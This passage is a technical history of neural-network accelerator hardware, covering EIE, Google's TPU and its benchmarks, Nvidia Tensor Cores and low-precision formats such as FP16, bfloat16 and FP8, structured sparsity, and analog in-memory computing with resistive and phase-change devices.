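EIE is a chip design for running neural networks that have been compressed in two steps. The first step removes the least important weights, which left 4% to 25% of the weights in the layers tested. The second replaces each remaining weight with a 4-bit index into a table of 16 shared values. Neither step reduced accuracy, but together they left an irregular matrix that GPUs process inefficiently. EIE stores each column of this matrix as a list of nonzero weights, each with a 4-bit count of the zeros immediately before it. A column containing 0, 0, 5, 0, 7 becomes the weights 5 and 7 with the counts 2 and 1.

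EIE spreads the matrix rows over 64 processing elements. A control unit finds the next nonzero input and sends it to all of them with its column number. Each element multiplies this input by the nonzero weights in its share of the column and adds the products to its running sums. In many networks about 70% of the inputs to a layer are zero as well, and EIE skips their columns. Some elements have more nonzero weights than others, so each has a queue of eight inputs to even out the work.

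In simulation, EIE was 189 times faster than an Intel CPU and 13 times faster than an Nvidia Titan X GPU on nine layers, and used 3,400 times less energy than the GPU. The CPU and GPU times came from real hardware running uncompressed networks one input at a time. With batches of 64, the GPU took less time per input than EIE on seven of the nine layers, although it still used far more power. EIE is therefore faster mainly in applications that cannot wait to collect a batch.

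According to *Retrospective* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the counts of zeros take up half of the weight storage, and each multiplier needs several other circuits to find its next weight. Later chips reduced this overhead by requiring the zeros to follow a regular pattern. Xu and colleagues warn that indexing and unevenly divided work can cancel the savings from irregular zeros. *Retrospective* adds that keeping all weights in SRAM became difficult once language models had tens of billions of them. But 4-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic returned in software for language models, whose decode stage is memory-bound in the same way.

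### How a systolic array multiplies

Google's chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), works on ordinary dense matrices. Its designers left out support for zeros because they had no time to add it. To save energy they used a systolic array, a design from the 1970s in which data move from one multiplier to the next at every tick of the clock. The TPU's version is weight stationary. A 2 × 2 array is enough to show how it works. Take these weights W and two input vectors, which form the columns of X:

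```
W = 1 2      X = 5 6      WX = 19 22
    3 4          7 8           43 50
```

Each of the four cells stores one weight. The left column, which calculates the first output, holds 1 and 2, and the right column holds 3 and 4. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right per cycle, while sums move down. The top row receives 5 and then 6. The bottom row receives 7 and then 8, starting one cycle later so that each product is added to the correct sum.

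| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 2) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The numbers in bold leave the array as finished outputs. The array reads each input from memory once but uses it twice, and it doesn't write unfinished sums back to memory. In a 256 × 256 array, each input is used in 256 multiplications. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, estimates that this reduces the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold compared with a CPU. The cells are idle half the time in this small example, but a longer stream of inputs keeps every cell busy except at the start and end. The TPU can also send the next block of inputs right behind the previous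 one.

### The design of the first TPU

Google designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months, and it began running in data centers in 2015. It is a card that fits into a server's disk slot. Its array has 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit integers and runs at 700 megahertz, which gives a peak of 92 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Training at the time used floating-point numbers, but developers could usually convert a trained network's weights to 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer multiplication uses about one sixth as much energy and chip area as a 16-bit floating-point one.

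The chip has 28 MiB of SRAM. Of this, 24 MiB holds the inputs and outputs of layers, so they do not have to go to DRAM between layers, and 4 MiB collects the sums that leave the array. The weights are in 8 GiB of separate DRAM. The array holds one 256 × 256 block of weights while the next block moves into a second set of registers.

The TPU receives its instructions from the server's CPU instead of fetching them itself, and a single instruction can start a multiplication that lasts thousands of cycles. There are about a dozen instructions, and the five main ones read inputs from the server, read weights, multiply, apply the nonlinear function, and send the results back. The chip has no caches, branch prediction or speculative execution, so its control circuits take up only 2% of its area. Those features make a CPU faster on average, but omitting them made the TPU's running time easier to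 predict, and Google needed nearly every request to finish on time.

### Measurements against a CPU and a GPU

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both of which Google was using in 2015. They tested the chips on six networks that represented 95% of the neural network inference in Google's data centers. These included part of Google Translate, a network from the Go program AlphaGo, and RankBrain, which ranks search results. Two of the six were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), made of fully connected layers; two were LSTMs, which process sequences step by step; and two were convolutional networks (CNNs).

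The TPU often had to wait for weights. Its array can process one input vector per cycle, but loading a new block of weights from DRAM at 34 gigabytes per second takes about 1,350 cycles. To stay busy, the array has to use each weight about 1,350 times. The first MLP used each weight 200 times, once for every example in its batch, so its roofline limit is about 15% of peak speed. The following table gives this limit and the measured results for each network. Speeds in the last two columns are per die and include the time the CPU spends communicating with the accelerator.

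| Network | Uses of each weight | Roofline limit (TOPS) | Measured (TOPS) | K80 speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (CPU = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 | 2.7 | 71.0 |

The MLPs and LSTMs, which made up 90% of the TPU's work in July 2016, were memory-bound. CNNs made up only 5%, although all nine papers on neural network accelerators at a leading computer architecture conference that year dealt with them. CNN1 reuses its weights enough on average to avoid being memory-bound, but its fully connected layers use each weight only 32 times, and some of its convolutional layers are too narrow to fill the array.

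Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. The GPU did badly partly because of limits on response time. For MLP0, the developers required 99% of requests to finish within 7 milliseconds. To come close to this limit, the CPU and GPU could process only 16 requests at a time, which kept them at about 40% of their maximum throughput. The TPU could process 200 at a time and reached 80% of its maximum.

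The TPU drew about 40 watts when busy, compared with 98 for one of the K80's two dies. Excluding the host server's power, it did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt as the GPU and 41 to 83 times as much as the CPU. It was less efficient when lightly loaded, still drawing 88% of its full power at 10% load on CNN0.

Jouppi and colleagues also modeled changes to the chip. Replacing its DRAM with the graphics memory used in the K80 would have made it about three times as fast on Google's mix of networks, for roughly 10 more watts. Enlarging the array to 512 × 512 would have made it slightly slower. LSTM1, for example, has 600 × 600 matrices, which need either nine 256 × 256 blocks or four 512 × 512 blocks. The nine smaller blocks take 18 microseconds, while the four larger ones take 32 because more of their space is empty.

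### Nvidia's objection

The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* noted that the K80 was two generations behind Nvidia's current chips when Google published these results in April 2017, and quoted Ian Buck of Nvidia as saying that the company had designed it in 2009. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU* reported Nvidia's response that its newer P40 could beat the TPU.

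Google replied that the P40 did not exist in early 2015, when it was installing the TPU. The K80 was therefore a reasonable choice for judging whether the project had been worthwhile, but not for judging GPUs in general. The P40 peaked at 47 TOPS for 8-bit integers, and De Maesschalck (2017), in *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims*, observed that the TPU was still almost twice as fast. But peak speed matters little for memory-bound networks, and the P40's memory had about ten times the TPU's bandwidth. The P40 may well have been faster on most of Google's work, depending on how large a batch it could process within 7 milliseconds.

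The TPU's advantage in energy efficiency is harder to dismiss. Based on rated power, its peak speed per watt was 6.5 times the P40's, even though it was made with an older process (28 nanometers instead of 16). The comparison with the CPU needs a larger correction, because the CPU ran the networks in floating point. When Google's engineers rewrote one network to use 8-bit integers, it ran about 3.5 times faster on the CPU. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's performance per watt would still have been 12 to 24 times the CPU's, down from 41 to 83 times.

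### Google's ten lessons from later TPUs

The first TPU could not train networks. Jouppi recalls that in late 2014, before the first chips came back from the factory, the team realized that a lack of training capacity was limiting how many models Google could produce, so the team began to design a training chip. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google then roughly alternated between training and inference chips until 2026, when it introduced one of each.

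In 2021 Google's TPU team published a paper on ten lessons from its first three generations of chips. Those lessons had shaped the TPUv4i, a 2020 inference chip. InfoQ's *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Tensor Processing Units* (2022) and Somers's lecture slides, *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2023), summarize the paper.

Three lessons are about the cost of hardware. Arithmetic circuits improve faster than wires and SRAM, so the designers could give the TPUv4i four matrix units but had to focus more on memory, and they added 128 megabytes of SRAM. They also learned to compare chips by total cost of ownership, which includes years of electricity and cooling, rather than by purchase price. The third lesson is that inference chips should work with air cooling, because they have to be in data centers near users all over the world, and many of those data centers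 have no liquid cooling.

Three more are about software. A new chip should be similar enough to its predecessor to benefit from existing compiler work. It should also reproduce the predecessor's results, so that developers can move a model to it without validating the model again. Some applications also need floating-point arithmetic, even for inference. Converting a network to 8-bit integers had taken developers time, and some networks lost too much accuracy. The TPUv4i supports both 8-bit integer and floating-point arithmetic.

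The remaining four are about the applications. Response time, rather than batch size, limits an inference service, so a chip that is fast enough can use large batches. Most services also need to keep several models ready on one chip and switch between them quickly. This favors fast DRAM over a design like EIE, whose SRAM has to hold all the weights. The memory and computation that models need also grew by about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a chip that takes two years to design and stays in use for three would finish its life running models 7.6 times as large as those its designers started with.

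The neural network workload changes with each research breakthrough, so it was less stable than chip designers had assumed in 2013. None of the six networks in the 2017 TPU evaluation was a transformer, the type behind today's language models. BERT, a transformer for understanding text, appeared in 2018, and by 2020 such models made up 28% of Google's inference work on TPUs.

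## 2017 to 2022: matrix units and shorter number formats

Google built a separate chip for neural networks, while Nvidia added small matrix units, called Tensor Cores, to its existing line of GPUs. Tensor Cores first appeared in 2017 in the V100, a data-center GPU of the Volta generation. Patel and Chen (2025) report in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* that Nvidia added them only a few months before it sent the V100's design to the factory.

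The V100 reached its top speed only with 16-bit numbers, but most researchers trained networks with 32-bit ones. Its new matrix units were therefore of little use for training until someone showed that a network could learn just as well with shorter numbers.

### What a Tensor Core computes

A Tensor Core computes D = A × B + C, where all four are 4 × 4 matrices. Each of the 16 entries of D takes four multiplications and four additions, so the whole step takes 64 multiply-adds. The Tensor Core completes all 64 in one clock cycle, whereas an ordinary arithmetic unit completes one. To multiply larger matrices, a program splits them into blocks and uses the D from each step as the C in the next, adding each new product to a running sum.

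The V100 has 640 Tensor Cores and runs at 1.53 gigahertz, which gives 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion, or 125 trillion, operations per second (NVIDIA, 2017). The ordinary 32-bit units on the same chip reach 15.7 trillion. At peak speed, the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product from the first section would take about 9 milliseconds on the ordinary units and 1.1 milliseconds on the Tensor Cores.

Memory bandwidth did not keep pace with computing speed. The V100 had 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, which puts the corner of its roofline at 17 operations per byte for the ordinary units and 139 for the Tensor Cores. *The World's Most Advanced Data Center GPU* reports that in Nvidia's own tests, the V100 multiplied large matrices a little over 9 times as fast as its predecessor, the P100, although its peak speed was 12 times as high.

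### Spreading the cost of an instruction

Like a CPU, a GPU spends far more energy on handling a simple instruction than on the arithmetic in it. Dally (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, puts this fixed cost at about 30 picojoules per instruction in *Hardware for Deep Learning*. His figures are for the 45-nanometer generation. Stanford's *Hardware Acceleration of DNNs* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the resulting overheads for three 16-bit instructions:

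| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Total per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 31.5 pJ |
| Dot product of four pairs | 4 | 6 pJ | 500% | 9 pJ |
| 4 × 4 matrix product | 64 | 110 pJ | 27% | 2.2 pJ |

The matrix instruction uses about 14 times less energy per multiply-add than an instruction that does a single multiply-add, although the arithmetic itself takes no less energy. The V100's actual matrix instruction is larger than the one in the table. It multiplies an 8 × 4 block by a 4 × 8 block, which takes 256 multiply-adds.

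If instructions add an overhead of 27%, eliminating them would save at most a fifth of the energy. Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020) therefore argue in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that specialized instructions give a programmable chip most of the benefit of a specialized one. Their example is Nvidia's T4 GPU, which has nearly the same arithmetic speed per watt as Goya, a chip that the start-up Habana designed for inference. Goya still classified about twice as many images per joule, which they attribute to its lower-power memory. According to the Stanford slides, another specialized circuit, in Nvidia's Xavier chip for cars, is about twice as efficient as the V100's matrix instructions, partly because it switches off multipliers when an input is zero. A twofold gain is still useful, but it is far smaller than the 25- to 29-fold lead in work per watt that the first TPU had over the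 K80.

Nvidia made the instructions much larger in the next two generations, Ampere (the A100) and Hopper (the H100):

| GPU | Year | Threads sharing an instruction | Multiply-adds per instruction | 16-bit peak (teraFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 8 | 256 | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 32 | 2,048 | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 128 | up to 262,144 | about 1,000 |

Larger blocks also reuse each number more often, as larger tiles do. But they leave more of the hardware idle when the matrices are small, as would the larger array that Google considered for its TPU.

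Supplying the Tensor Cores with data became a separate problem. On the V100, threads copied data from main memory to shared memory through registers that the matrix instructions also needed. The A100 can copy data directly from main memory to shared memory while the arithmetic continues. On the H100, a single thread can start copying a large block, and the Tensor Cores can read their inputs directly from shared memory. Patel and Chen explain that Nvidia also enlarged the shared memory because the Tensor Cores doubled in speed with each generation while the delay in fetching data from main memory did not fall.

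### The number formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, an exponent and a mantissa. Its value is

± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

where the bias is a constant that makes room for negative powers. Take the 8-bit format E4M3, which has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a bias of 7. The bits `0 1010 011` mean binary 1.011, or 1.375, times 2^(10 − 7), which is 11. More exponent bits give a format a wider range, and more mantissa bits give it finer steps. The last column of this table shows what each format stores when a program gives it the number 11.3.

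| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Bytes in memory | 11.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 4 | 11.3000002 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 4 | 11.296875 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2 | 11.3125 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 11.296875 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 12 |
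| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 1 | 11 |

A format also has "subnormal" numbers, which are smaller than its smallest normal value and less precise. In FP16 they go down to 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

The V100's Tensor Cores accept only FP16. The A100 added bfloat16, a format Google had developed for its TPUs by dropping the last 16 mantissa bits of FP32. It also added TF32, for programs that keep their data in 32 bits. The Tensor Core shortens each TF32 mantissa to 10 bits before multiplying, which speeds up the arithmetic but leaves memory traffic unchanged. The H100 added the two FP8 formats.

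Shorter mantissas save a lot of chip area because a multiplier has to combine every mantissa bit of one number with every mantissa bit of the other. Counting the leading 1, FP32 takes 24 × 24 = 576 combinations and FP16 takes 11 × 11 = 121, a ratio of 4.8. Dally's slides list 7,700 square micrometers for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier and 1,640 for a 16-bit one, a ratio of 4.7. The energy per multiplication falls from 3.7 to 1.1 picojoules. By the same count, bfloat16 takes 64 combinations, E4M3 takes 16 and E5M2 takes nine. A complete matrix unit shrinks less because it still adds up the products in a longer format. A 32-bit floating-point adder takes 4,184 square micrometers, more than twice the area of the 16-bit multiplier.

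Memory traffic falls in proportion to the length of the numbers. A memory-bound program can run up to twice as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, and the same memory holds twice as many weights.

### Training with 16-bit numbers

Training entirely in FP16 may fail because many of the values involved are very small. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), from Baidu and Nvidia, solved this with three changes.

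"Mixed Precision Training" describes a method that keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32. Suppose a weight is 1 and each training step should add 0.0003 to it. FP16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so the sum rounds back to 1, and the weight is unchanged even after a thousand steps. With a master copy, the program adds the updates in FP32 and makes a new FP16 copy for each forward and backward pass. A Mandarin speech recognizer trained without the master copy had an 80% relative loss in accuracy. Storing both copies takes six bytes per weight instead of four, but training needs only about half as much memory overall, because most of the memory holds layer inputs, which are stored in FP16.

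Some networks trained with FP16 matched their usual accuracy only when they added up products in FP32. FP16 can lose small numbers when they are added to a large total. For example, an FP16 program that counts upward in ones gets stuck at 2,048, because the next number it can store is 2,050. The V100's Tensor Cores can multiply in FP16 and add in FP32.

The third change, loss scaling, rescues small gradients, the numbers that tell the program how to correct each weight. Take a gradient of 2⁻²⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸:

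1. The smallest positive FP16 number is 2⁻²⁴, four times as large, so the gradient rounds to zero and the network learns nothing from it.
2. With loss scaling, the program multiplies the network's error (the "loss") by 8 before the backward pass. By the chain rule of calculus, every gradient also becomes 8 times as large. This one becomes 2⁻²³, which FP16 can store.
3. After the backward pass, the program converts the gradient to FP32 and divides it by 8. The result is 2⁻²⁶ again, which is well within the range of FP32.
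4. The program uses this value to correct the master copy of the weight.

An object detector, Multibox SSD, needed gradients of this size to train. Its training diverged in plain FP16, but with a scaling factor of 8 it reached an average precision of 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. A large language model of the time needed a factor of 128. Without scaling, it seemed to train normally for 300,000 steps before going wrong. Six image classifiers needed no scaling and came within 0.3 percentage points of their FP32 accuracy.

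If the factor is too large, scaled gradients above 65,504 overflow to infinity and ruin the weights. Current software therefore adjusts the factor during training. After an overflow, it skips the step and lowers the factor, then raises it again after a long run of steps without overflow (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A single fixed factor may not preserve every gradient. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer became zero in plain FP16, and more than a third were still zero with a factor of 65,536.

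Programmers can leave out loss scaling with bfloat16 because it has the same range as FP32. Patel and Chen call it the de facto standard among 16-bit formats. The steps between bfloat16 values are coarser, about 0.8% of a number's size, so the master copy remains important, especially in long training runs with small corrections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that short fine-tuning runs with large corrections often work without the master copy.

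Narang and colleagues measured speed-ups of 2 to 6 times over FP32 for individual operations on the V100 when arithmetic or memory bandwidth was the limit. They left the speed of complete networks to later work because the software was still at an early stage. Their accuracy results were more important, because they showed that Tensor Cores could be used for training without changing the networks or their settings.

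### FP8 in 2022

Researchers had been training networks with 8-bit floating-point numbers since 2018. According to *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023), the first studies used E5M2, and Sun and colleagues proposed combining it with E4M3 in 2019. In September 2022, Nvidia, Arm and Intel published a joint specification for both formats, with test results, in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022). The paper recommends E4M3 for weights and layer inputs, which need precision, and E5M2 for gradients, which need range. E4M3 has no code for infinity, and using the freed bit patterns for ordinary numbers raises its largest value from 240 to 448.

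Even so, the range is too narrow for one scaling factor to suit every matrix, so software chooses one for each. If the largest entry in a matrix is 0.02, the program multiplies the matrix by 22,400, which brings that entry to 448. It reverses the scaling once for each entry of the product, which takes little computation compared with the thousands of multiply-adds that produce the entry. Nvidia's later 4-bit formats give each small block of a matrix its own factor.

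Micikevicius and colleagues used FP8 to train image classifiers, translation systems and language models with up to 175 billion weights, keeping the same settings as in 16-bit training. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 76.76% accuracy with FP8 and 76.71% without. Three quarters of the way through training, the largest language model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 6.68 with FP8 and 6.65 with bfloat16. They judge all these differences to be within the normal variation between training runs, except the one for a small image network called MobileNet v2. But FP8 was slightly worse for 12 of the 13 image classifiers and for all five GPT models. Random variation would rarely produce such a pattern, so FP8 probably reduces accuracy slightly.

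The experiments also only simulated FP8, by rounding the inputs of each matrix multiplication to values that FP8 can represent and then doing the arithmetic in 16-bit hardware. This method could not reveal a weakness in the H100's real FP8 circuits. Patel and Chen report that the circuits keep only 13 mantissa bits when adding up products, although Nvidia describes the sums as FP32. To protect accuracy, programs have to move the partial sums to the ordinary 32-bit units at regular intervals.

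For inference, the main alternative was the 8-bit integer (INT8), as in the first TPU. Integers are evenly spaced, so when a few values are much larger than the rest, the steps can be too coarse for the smaller ones. If the largest value in a matrix is 60, INT8 has steps of about 0.47, and a typical value of 0.2 becomes zero. E4M3 has finer steps near zero and stores 0.2 as roughly 0.201. When Micikevicius and colleagues converted a trained BERT model to INT8, its score on a reading test fell from 88.2 to 76.9, compared with 88.1 for E4M3.

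*FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) argues that FP8 should not replace INT8. It finds INT8 more accurate for most networks without such outliers, particularly if training takes the rounding into account, and suggests keeping 16-bit inputs in the few layers that have outliers. It also estimates that FP8 multiply-add circuits are 50% to 180% less efficient than INT8 ones. This is a strong argument for using INT8 in phone and camera chips, which only run trained networks. Data-center GPUs also train networks, and using FP8 for both tasks avoids the conversion to integers that had taken Google's developers time and reduced accuracy.

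### Structured sparsity doubled the peak figures

Shorter numbers make each multiplication simpler, while sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications altogether. Earlier chips such as EIE skipped zeros wherever they occurred, which required extra circuits and divided the work unevenly. The A100 supports a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions. For the weights 0, 5, 0, 7 and the inputs a, b, c, d, it stores 5 and 7 with positions 2 and 4, selects b and d, and computes 5b + 7d. Every group takes two multiplications, so no multiplier has to wait for another.

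This allowed Nvidia to quote peak speeds twice as high. Dally's slides list the H100 at 2 petaFLOPS for ordinary FP8 matrices and 4 for sparse ones, and use the larger number to summarise the chip. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that "nobody used it", because developers had to remove half of a model's weights and then retrain it. This is slightly exaggerated, since Patel and Chen mention Chinese laboratories, a few research papers and experiments at Meta, but they agree that most laboratories ignored the feature.

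Because the least important weights are not evenly distributed, a program that has to delete two weights from every group of four will sometimes delete important ones, and retraining does not always restore the lost accuracy. The speed-up was also smaller than promised. Single sparse instructions could run twice as fast, but complete matrix multiplications on the H100 fell far short of that, partly because Nvidia's library was poorly optimized and partly because of the chip's power limit. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) points out that programmers also had to use new low-level instructions on the A100, since the older programming interface did not support sparsity.

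Shorter number formats saved more memory than 2:4 sparsity and were easier to adopt. With 16-bit weights, the 2:4 pattern reduces each group of four from 64 bits to 36, including the positions of the two weights it keeps. Storing all four weights in 4 bits each takes 16 bits plus a small amount for scaling factors, and often requires no retraining. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin GPU extended 2:4 sparsity to layer inputs, and the chip chooses which inputs to set to zero while the model runs.

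### Graphcore and Habana

The Stanford slides describe Nvidia's approach as "evolve, don't replace". Customers got matrix units and kept their CUDA programs, and Nvidia's libraries used the new units for them. A competitor had to offer enough extra speed to make rewriting software worthwhile, which became harder as Tensor Cores removed most of the GPU's disadvantage in efficiency.

Graphcore, founded in Bristol, England, in 2016, moved further from the GPU than most. Its processor, the IPU, has more than a thousand cores that each run their own program from their own SRAM. Because the cores do not work in lockstep like the threads of a warp, irregular calculations with many branches lose less time. The 2020 version had 900 megabytes of SRAM, enough for 450 million 16-bit weights. But the language model GPT-3, published the same year, had 175 billion weights, which would have filled the SRAM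 of nearly 390 IPUs without leaving room for the other data that training has to store. Graphcore's systems also had ordinary DRAM outside the chip, but it was much slower than the HBM in a GPU. The most important new models consisted of large, regular matrix products, which GPUs already handled well, and needed more fast memory than the IPU had. Investors valued Graphcore at about $2.8 billion in 2020. The Japanese company SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than the roughly $700 million Graphcore had raised.

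Habana, the maker of Goya, stayed closer to mainstream designs. Its chips had matrix units, and its Gaudi training chip also had HBM. Intel bought the company in 2019 for about $2 billion and continued the Gaudi line, but missed its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024.

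## 2008 to 2023: memory devices that multiply

Shorter numbers and larger matrix instructions made multiplication more efficient, but a digital chip still has to bring every weight from memory to a multiplier. In-memory computing instead multiplies inside the memory where the weights are stored. Device physicists took a strong interest in this approach after 2008, when researchers at Hewlett-Packard reported that they had made a memristor, a component whose electrical resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. An adjustable resistor that keeps its setting can both store a weight and multiply by it.

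### Multiplying with Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws

A resistor's conductance G, measured in siemens, is the inverse of its resistance. By Ohm's law, a voltage V across the resistor produces a current of V × G. In a crossbar, a resistor connects each horizontal wire to each vertical wire where they cross. The chip puts one input voltage on each row. Every resistor in a column passes its current into the same vertical wire, where by Kirchhoff's current law the currents add up. The total for column j is

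Iⱼ = V₁G₁ⱼ + V₂G₂ⱼ + … + VₙGₙⱼ

which is the dot product of the inputs and the weights in that column.

A conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually give each weight two devices and subtract one current from the other. Take these weights and inputs:

```
W =  3  1      x = 1      Wx = 5
    -2  4          2           6
```

If one unit of weight is 10 microsiemens (µS) and one unit of input is 0.1 volts, one unit of output is a current of 1 microamp (µA).

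| | Output 1, plus | Output 1, minus | Output 2, plus | Output 2, minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.1 V) | 30 µS: 3 µA | 0 | 0 | 20 µS: 2 µA |
| Row 2 (0.2 V) | 10 µS: 2 µA | 0 | 40 µS: 8 µA | 0 |
| Column total | 5 µA | 0 | 8 µA | 2 µA |

The outputs are 5 − 0 = 5 and 8 − 2 = 6. All the multiplications happen at once, and a larger crossbar takes only a little longer. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) reports multiplying a 256 × 256 matrix by a vector in 0.13 to 0.52 microseconds, depending on the precision. A crossbar doesn't fetch weights, so its matrix-vector products are not memory-bound.

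But changing the weights takes a long time. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) estimates that setting one device accurately takes 56 microseconds. At that rate, setting a 256 × 256 array one device at a time would take 3.7 seconds, whereas the first TPU loaded a block of weights that size in about 2 microseconds. A crossbar chip therefore has to hold the entire network before it starts, so its capacity limits the network's size.

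### What changes inside each device

Researchers have tried several kinds of memory in crossbars:

- **Resistive memory**, which includes most memristors, has a thin layer of insulating oxide between two metal electrodes. A voltage pushes oxygen atoms out of place and leaves a conductive filament. The opposite voltage partly breaks it.
- **Phase-change memory** contains an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium. A short, strong pulse melts a small region, which freezes into a disordered state that conducts poorly. Weaker pulses let it crystallize, and the crystal conducts well.
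- **Ferroelectric devices** contain a crystal in which a voltage shifts charged atoms. The atoms stay in their new positions and make a neighboring transistor conduct more or less.
- **Flash** traps electrons on an insulated piece of the transistor, where they oppose the current.

The figures below for resistive and phase-change memory come mainly from the chips described by Wan et al. and Le Gallo et al. The endurance figures are typical orders of magnitude, and individual devices differ widely.

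| Device | Noise and variation | Drift | Writing | Writes before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive | Settings scatter by about 7% of the range | Mostly in the first second | 8 or 9 one-microsecond pulses, from 1.2 V upward | 10⁶ to 10⁹ |
| Phase-change | Equivalent to 3- or 4-bit weights | Continues for as long as the device is in use | Up to 30 pulses of up to 700 µA | 10⁷ to 10⁹ |
| Ferroelectric | Large in small devices, which have few crystal grains | Slow fading of the stored state | Little energy, because almost no current flows | 10⁵ to 10¹⁰ |
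| Flash | Low | Slow leakage over years | About 10 V, microseconds to milliseconds | 10⁴ to 10⁵ |

Writing an analog weight takes several pulses because identical pulses have different effects on different devices. The chip applies a pulse, reads the conductance and corrects it until it is close enough to the target. *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware* lists nanosecond switching among the advantages of resistive memory, but that is the speed of a single switch, and an analog weight needs repeated corrections.

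In phase-change memory, the conductance falls over time according to

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^−ν

With ν = 0.05, for example, a device loses about 11% of its conductance each time its age increases tenfold. Between one minute and one day after programming, it loses 30%. Multiplying the outputs by a constant would correct this if all devices drifted equally, but ν varies between devices, so the weights also change relative to each other.

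### Why training is harder than inference

A device for inference needs accurate settings that stay the same. Training instead requires gentle, symmetric changes in conductance, according to IBM slides by Narayanan (2019). It makes many small corrections to each weight, and an increase followed by an equal decrease should leave the weight where it started. Phase-change memory lacks this symmetry because its conductance can rise gradually as the alloy crystallizes but drops abruptly when the alloy is melted.

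The corrections are also much smaller than the devices can represent. Even 16-bit numbers were too coarse to accumulate them, and an analog weight is accurate to only about 4 bits. Rewriting each weight at every step of a 300,000-step training run would also wear out most flash cells.

IBM researchers worked around the problem in *Equivalent-accuracy accelerated neural-network training using analogue memory* (2018) by adding a capacitor to each weight. The capacitor received the small corrections, since adding or removing charge is nearly symmetric. They periodically transferred the accumulated correction to phase-change devices for long-term storage. They also regularly reversed the sign of the capacitor's contribution so that the errors of an imperfect circuit would cancel out.

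The largest experiment had 204,900 weights. According to slides by Tsai (2020), accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 82% in IBM's first attempt in 2014 to 98%, equal to software. In the tests on color photographs, however, only the final layer was trained on phase-change devices, because the convolutional layers used weights already trained in software.

IBM Research's *The future of AI needs better compute* explains that the experiment used real phase-change devices for every weight but simulated the capacitors and other conventional circuits. Its figure of 28 TOPS/W (trillion operations per second per watt) was an early estimate for future chips and covered only fully connected layers. The experiment is good evidence that imperfect devices can be used in accurate training, but it did not measure how much energy a complete training chip would save.

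*Mixed-precision architecture based on computational memory for training deep neural networks* (2018) proposes accumulating the corrections in digital memory instead, much as GPU training accumulates them in a 32-bit master copy. In simulation, a two-layer network trained this way recognized 97.4% of handwritten digits.

### ISAAC and the cost of converters

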